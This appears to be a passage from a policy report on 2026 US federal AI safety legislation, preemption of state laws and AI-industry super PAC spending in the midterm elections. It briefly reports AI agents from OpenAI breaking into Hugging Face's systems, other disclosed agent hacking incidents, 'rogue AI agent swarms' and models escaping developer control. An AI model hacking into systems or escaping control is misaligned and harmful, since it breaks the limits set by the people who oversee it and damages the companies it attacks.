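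On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would mainly have given developers federal duties in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, as they must in California. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze.

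Both sides have a reasonable argument. At the December panel that Keith covered, CCIA's Matt Schruers said that some laws require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the data they would need to do it. He warned that small companies might withdraw from states where complying is difficult. Fiefia answered that "three years is a lifetime in AI", so a freeze could stop states from responding to new dangers. EPIC's Alan Butler thought Congress could satisfy both sides by copying the strongest state protections into federal law. Companies would then have a single set of rules, but these would be much stricter than they have asked for.

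Blackburn's defection led supporters of preemption to exempt child-safety laws in later proposals. Trump's order told officials to exclude those laws from the preemption they would recommend to Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would also keep state rules that protect minors. Such exemptions could divide the 2025 coalition by satisfying parents' groups and leaving AI safety groups to oppose preemption alone.

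### Did the incidents of 2026 change the agenda?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other cases of their agents hacking into companies' systems. No disclosed incident has caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But the incidents gave people evidence of a danger that had previously sounded speculative.

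The break-in fits what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler soon cited it when announcing the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal standards agency for ways to identify and control AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down.

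The incidents also helped bills that already existed. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 to create a federal programme for assessing and monitoring advanced AI. A year later they asked congressional leaders for a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes their letter, in which they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubts about the danger. Obernolte and Trahan had also published their first draft before the break-in. The incidents can therefore explain why more people in Congress wanted to discuss frontier AI, but much of what they discussed had been drafted earlier.

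Attention peaked in September, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't be the whole explanation. In the second week of that month, Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic partly because people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke up, and AI company employees appealed together in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development in an essay with a similar title, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

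Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) links the growing alarm to Coxon's resignation and reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide after the company leaders' appeals. Solender noted several new bipartisan efforts in the week after the employees spoke out. The main coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate only on 16 September, when the subject was already in the news.

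This order of events suggests that incidents made the danger believable and that people inside the companies then drew most of the attention in September. Advocacy groups mainly supplied demands. They may have done more than the dates suggest, because they had spent years briefing the staff who now needed proposals. But the press again gave more access to people from the industry, including those attacking it.

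Despite the attention, political leaders still disagreed about regulating AI. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and compared calls for regulation to an industry asking for its own bankruptcy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush, and the House recessed until after the election.

### How far did the Senate get?

The most promising talks were between the Republican leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters, they discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. They were also considering a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models, and a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

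On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were divided over how far to go. By 16 September, the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

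### What did the advocates want?

The letter of 16 September came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns on AI policy, and 19 other organisations. The signatories included Encode and the Secure AI Project, which had sponsored SB 53, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Common Sense Media. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed too. So at least some of the groups that care most about children were still in the coalition, despite the exemptions for children's laws. No union signed, though unions had helped to fight the moratorium.

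The groups made three main demands. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. They wanted mandatory independent audits of models, including those that companies use only internally. They also wanted a federal law to set minimum requirements that states could exceed. They called these demands the least they would expect, and mentioned whistleblower protection and rules for children's chatbots as further steps.

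The third demand conflicted with the plan under discussion in the Senate, which would have displaced some state laws. The groups may therefore have made a deal harder to reach, but their letter came after the talks had run into trouble. Neither Cruz nor Klobuchar has said publicly which clause divided them.

Two weeks later, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Under the one-page accord, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and report to an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,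 2026) describes it as voluntary.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had quietly shown members of Congress the company's own draft bill. A spokesperson confirmed that the draft followed a framework Anthropic had published in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| | Coalition letter | White House accord | Anthropic's draft bill |
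|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets standards? | The government, in binding rules | The companies, which will meet regularly to agree on them | The law requires tests and safety plans, and developers write the plans |
| Who audits? | Independent auditors, by law | An outside auditor or evaluator working with each company, voluntarily | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay |
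| Who can block a release? | Not specified | Nobody outside the company | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What happens to state laws? | Stronger ones survive | No change, since the accord has no legal force | Federal law overrides some on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |

The accord nominally gave the coalition outside evaluation, but not the legal duty it had asked for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that no government-appointed auditor will check the companies and that the accord does not prescribe a testing method. The groups had already rejected voluntary commitments, writing that they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord says its measures could later become law, but opponents of legislation can also point to it as a reason to wait.

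Anthropic's draft comes much closer to the coalition's demands because it would make independent evaluation compulsory. However, it would also override some state laws. The government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

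Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, but he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. That bill would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order restricting or suspending a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". WLRN reports that companies could face civil or criminal penalties for disobeying an order.

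Requiring a judge's approval serves the sensible aim of protecting companies from arbitrary officials. It would also benefit Anthropic in particular. In June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and under the draft no agency could do that without a judge's approval. The private pitch also shows that a company can get a whole bill read in Congress, while a coalition of 20 groups sends a two-page letter.

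Access to the executive branch was also unequal. The White House told a handful of technology companies how it planned to review frontier models before release, but did not publish the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the details. Another nonprofit, Protect Democracy, sued for the plan under freedom of information law.

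### What changed after the midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and several prepared stronger bills. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would change the bill's preemption of state laws so that states could set stricter rules than the federal ones. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

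The coalition had publicly asked for the floor two months earlier, and state legislators and EPIC had called for it before that. Trahan's text moved towards their demands, but nobody has published evidence that the letter persuaded her. The election is a simpler explanation, since a Democrat who expects a Democratic majority no longer has to give up as much for Republican votes.

Senator Cantwell's framework of 7 October raises the same question. It would have a federal agency write safety standards and require independent audits before a developer releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. These provisions closely match the coalition's first two demands. Cantwell had already taken part in the Senate talks and helped defeat the moratorium, so she may have needed little persuading. Her framework is more important than most because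 she is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. They propose to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In November, House members of both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. They want it to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

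Democrats have not agreed on who should lead the work. Senator John Hickenlooper asked for a select committee on AI, but WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that other senators were noncommittal. Cruz opposed the committee but hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. On 4 December, WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reported no consensus on preemption or on which ideas belong in a final law.

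New groups are still joining. In December, Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though people who think so may not support a halt.

Congress may pass a law on chip exports sooner. In the autumn, the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, and leaders of both parties then backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Unlike the agent incidents, this focusing event came when legislators had bills ready, a foreign rival to blame, and the defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass anyway.

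### Is it easier to block a law than to pass one?

In Congress, advocates have so far had more success defending existing AI policy than changing it. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and his colleagues that the side defending existing policy usually has the advantage. Advocates defending state laws won in 2025, while those asking for new federal duties got bills, hearings and a voluntary accord in 2026, but no law. The obstacles also differed. To remove the moratorium on state laws, opponents had to win over a few Republicans. To pass a safety law, supporters would have had to get it through a Republican House, find 60 votes in the Senate and get Trump's signature.

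Blocking a measure also takes less agreement than proposing one. Bannon and the Teamsters could oppose the moratorium together without agreeing on what an audit should cover. The 20 groups that wrote to the Senate had to agree on a proposal, and they did so partly by leaving out the hardest question, who may stop a release.

Two cases are limited evidence, however, and the moratorium was easier to defeat than an ordinary bill because it would have lasted ten years and its supporters had offered no federal protection in return. Opponents have not been able to stop the administration from pressuring states by executive order, which needs no vote. Supporters of preemption also need to win only once, so opponents have had to defeat it each time it returned.

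Democrats hold 56 Senate seats after the election, but they still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override him. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential", partly because state laws are putting pressure on Congress.

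Republicans and companies are likely to ask for preemption of state laws as part of any deal. Advocates would then have to either accept a federal law that limits the states or defeat the kind of safety law they have been asking for.

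## What did campaign money buy in the 2026 US elections?

Groups with opposing views on AI spent heavily on advertising about candidates in the November 2026 elections, which chose the Congress that will take up these bills. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. The elections are the clearest test so far of how much paid media can help either side, because much of the spending is on record and every race has a winner. But the groups often backed candidates who were almost certain to win, and the country swung so strongly to the Democrats that many close races might have ended the same way without the groups' spending.

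### Who paid for the advertising?

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also gave $25 million, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit. By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). It spends through a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission.

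Public First wants stricter rules and also has an arm for each party. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with a Republican, Chris Stewart. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

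A much smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose industry groups like Leading the Future. It describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

Super PACs have to name their donors, but nonprofits like Public First Action do not (The Texas Tribune, 2026). When such a nonprofit funds a super PAC, voters see the nonprofit's name and not the original donor's. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, reported that Anthropic barred the use of its gift on elections (Sledge, 2026). A forum post in May, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, pointed out that the source of the network's election money was therefore still unknown. Anthropic's condition is also weaker than it sounds, because a gift for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns.

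Leading the Future's biggest donors are public, but its payments are harder to trace. The Intercept found that the super PAC had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### What did the advertisements talk about?

Both networks largely avoided AI in their advertisements, and usually avoided each other's races too, according to a June report on ArcaMax. Particle's *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* lists immigration, Donald Trump and health care among the ads' themes. In Texas, an ad for the Republican Chris Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI.

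An advertisement about immigration can't persuade anyone to want lighter or stricter AI rules. These campaigns therefore tested whether spending can determine who gets elected, and they provide little evidence about whether paid advertising can change opinions on AI.

There were exceptions, such as in Kansas, where a conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, ran an advertisement that praised AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. But the industry's opponents were much keener to raise the subject. Truthdig's *AI’s No-Good, Very Bad Election* cites a Semafor count of more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

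### How much did the two sides spend?

Published totals differ because they cover different things.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future, all spending on the midterms | At least $54 million |
| NDTV Profit | Public First, by its own count | Over $63 million |
| White | All AI super PACs, House and Senate races only | $79 million |
| Sledge | Both main networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
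| UA.News | Leading the Future, primaries only | $27.4 million |
| Stan | Leading the Future, general election only | About $10 million |

The $79 million comes from White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*. Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, counts what super PACs reported spending for or against candidates for Congress. The networks' own totals are at least $117 million, even though White's figure also includes several smaller groups. Part of the difference is money that wasn't spent directly on congressional races. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who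 lost*. These two items account for only a small part of the gap, and the rest probably includes the nonprofit's work and the networks' running costs.

By the summer, Leading the Future had reported raising far more money than Public First Action, but on these totals it appears to have spent less. White found that $50.2 million of AI super PAC money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans.

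### Why are win rates misleading?

Bloomberg reported that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won (85 percent), compared with 10 of the 17 Public First backed (59 percent). News organisations had not yet called two of Leading the Future's races, so its final total may be slightly higher. Many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without its support, so its higher win rate does not show that its spending was more effective.

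The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, pioneered this approach, and its record shows how much safe seats can inflate a win rate. Fairshake claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 that were competitive. If it had lost all 18 competitive races, it could still have claimed a win rate of 80 percent.

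AI groups spent so little on close general elections that the November results were a weak test of what their money could do. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to such races. Public First also did less than it had planned. Carson said in the summer that the group would spend in 50 to 60 races, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Lieu's website.

AI groups did spend on some seats that were contested in the primaries or in November. The main ones appear below, with figures mostly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

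| Race | AI group and amount | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group, $4.1–4.8 million | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Rhett Marques, Republican | Lost |
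| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Aaron Flint, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis, Democrat | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Won |
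| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, over $300,000 in the primary | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |

A candidate's party predicts these results much better than which AI network backed the candidate. All three Democrats won, including the one Leading the Future backed, and six of the seven Republicans lost, including one of the Republicans Public First backed. Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the Republicans his network backed also did badly.

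Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 backing Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. This is the group's one result that a Democratic swing can't easily explain. But a single race is weak evidence, since incumbents also lose for reasons unconnected with outside money.

### Did money defeat Alex Bores?

Primaries are a better test because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing affects them all. AI groups spent more on the June Democratic primary for retiring Representative Jerry Nadler's Manhattan seat than on any other primary. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, came second to Micah Lasher.

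Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Fortune (2026) counts $19 million on Bores's side because it includes other groups that favour stricter rules. That brings its total for the race to $27 million, about a third of White's total for AI super PAC spending on congressional races.

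Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he did, although the other side spent about twice as much. Attacks may persuade more voters per dollar than praise does. But Leading the Future only needed someone else to win, and several well-known candidates were running, including a grandson of President Kennedy. Lasher won with just 39 percent. Nobody has shown that Bores would have won without the attacks. Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate his defeat, and Nathan Calvin of Encode said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that he thought the network knew it wasn't responsible.

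Leading the Future also didn't get a friendlier member of Congress, since Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. On election night he said he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", referring to the two AI companies behind the spending. Public First paid for advertising on a scale few House candidates see, but it could not get the sponsor of a frontier AI law elected in a strongly Democratic district. AI may not have decided most votes, as Fortune reported that it ranked 29th among 39 issues.

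The fight did get press coverage. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". A group that buys advertising against a candidate may therefore draw press coverage to that candidate's cause.

### Why did the South Carolina bet fail?

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, than it spent on any other candidate in a close general election. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024 and had chosen Graham for the race. She received 46.5 percent of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

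Reports disagree on how much AI money Graham received. White and Bloomberg put it at about $4.1 million, and Stan at $4.8 million. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) puts it at $4.5 million. Rouhandeh's figure is higher than White's but came out several days earlier, so late spending can't be the only reason for the differences. The counts probably include different committees. American Mission spent part of the money, and Building the Future, a new group linked to Leading the Future, spent the rest.

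Andrews used this support against her opponent, Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". She also campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection for children online. The advertising may have cost Graham votes by making the nickname more believable. But much of the money arrived in the final weeks, when the seat already looked in danger. Groups send money to candidates in trouble, so heavy spending can be correlated with defeat even if it helps the candidate a little.

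Other Republicans lost Senate seats with hardly any AI money, including Roger Marshall in Kansas, on whom AI groups spent $81,000. Several million dollars could not save Graham in a very bad year for Republicans, but that doesn't show that AI money caused her defeat.

### How much of the result was about AI?

Republicans had other problems. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Far larger spenders also failed. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, spent over $558 million and lost its five most expensive races.

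Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In other exit polling, 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Exit polling on a single subject probably overstates how much it mattered, because respondents can call many subjects a major factor. The 56 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with AI's 29th place in June, although the incidents involving AI agents happened between June and the election.

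Votes on data centres are clearer evidence, because those ballot measures dealt with nothing else. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and Bloomberg counted 43 cities that voted to restrict them. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that several successful Democrats, including Texas's new governor, Gina Hinojosa, and Ohio's Sherrod Brown, had campaigned on local anger about data centres. This anger could help advocates of frontier AI rules by making politicians warier of siding with the industry. But people who don't want a data centre near their homes may have no opinion about audits or incident reports, and politicians can satisfy them with planning rules that don't regulate AI models.

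The backlash fits Culpepper's account, in which business loses much of its advantage once voters pay attention. AI money was useful in June, when the contest was among Democrats who broadly agreed about AI. By November, Republicans had reason to worry about being publicly associated with it.

### Did the spending frighten legislators?

A super PAC can lose an election and still get what it wants if other politicians become afraid to oppose it. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior member would make little difference to AI law, and that the money spent on Bores was largely a message to other candidates. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding the issue.

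Most of what politicians did in public suggests that the spending did not deter them from regulating AI. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs. Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who had both written state AI laws, won seats in Congress. After Bores lost, members of both parties introduced more bills on frontier AI, and Democrats prepared stronger ones after November. The agent incidents probably explain much of this, so some legislators may have felt threatened by the spending but acted anyway because of the incidents.

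Candidates backed by Leading the Future did not always follow its agenda. Donalds supported state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom it supported with nearly $600,000, stressed innovation and competitiveness. That is closer to the network's position, but he may have held that view already.

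The best-documented retreat was by Leading the Future's own donors. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the network had named, said in October that he would not donate again. Public First said anger at the attacks on candidates like Bores had brought it new money.

None of this rules out deterrence, because a legislator who decides against sponsoring a bill leaves no record. Researchers could look for it by comparing how many AI bills state legislators, particularly those planning to run for Congress, introduced before and after June. They would need to separate the effect of the spending from that of the July incidents, perhaps by checking whether the number of bills fell more in districts where a super PAC could realistically threaten the legislator.

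Leading the Future may also gain from its safe-seat spending even if it frightens no one. White describes such spending as a way to buy or reward loyalty. A grateful member is more likely to take the group's calls, and Bloomberg notes that access is especially useful to a group that wants to block or dilute laws. The network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Safe-seat spending could therefore be a sensible way to help prevent a law, even if it has no effect on who wins.

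### What does it mean that Anthropic funds the other side?

Anthropic said it gave to Public First Action because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation received large sums, according to WYSU (2026). White told the station that the contest mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Both accounts can be true, as they could when Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

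These elections were therefore not a simple contest between business and civil society. Olson would have expected this much money to come from a few wealthy donors with a large stake in the outcome. Walker's research on patrons fits as well, since the side asking for regulation could match Leading the Future's spending only because rich people and an AI company also wanted regulation. Without their money, there might have been almost no spending to counter Leading the Future's $8 million against Bores.

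Company money has a political drawback. It let Lasher treat Bores's supporters and opponents as two corporations fighting over a seat, which equated a campaign for stricter rules with a campaign against them. Bloomberg likewise described both networks as enthusiastic promoters of AI. Voters who wanted much slower development, or no new data centres, had little reason to feel that either network represented them.

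It is less clear whether Anthropic's money affects what Public First asks for. Anthropic's gift was a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action reported by June, so the nonprofit could probably survive without it. In announcing the gift, Anthropic said that the group opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards", which leaves room for a deal on preemption. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, while the 20 groups that wrote to the Senate want stronger state laws to survive. If Congress has to choose between those positions in 2027, the one Public First supports will be better evidence of its independence than its statements about its donors.
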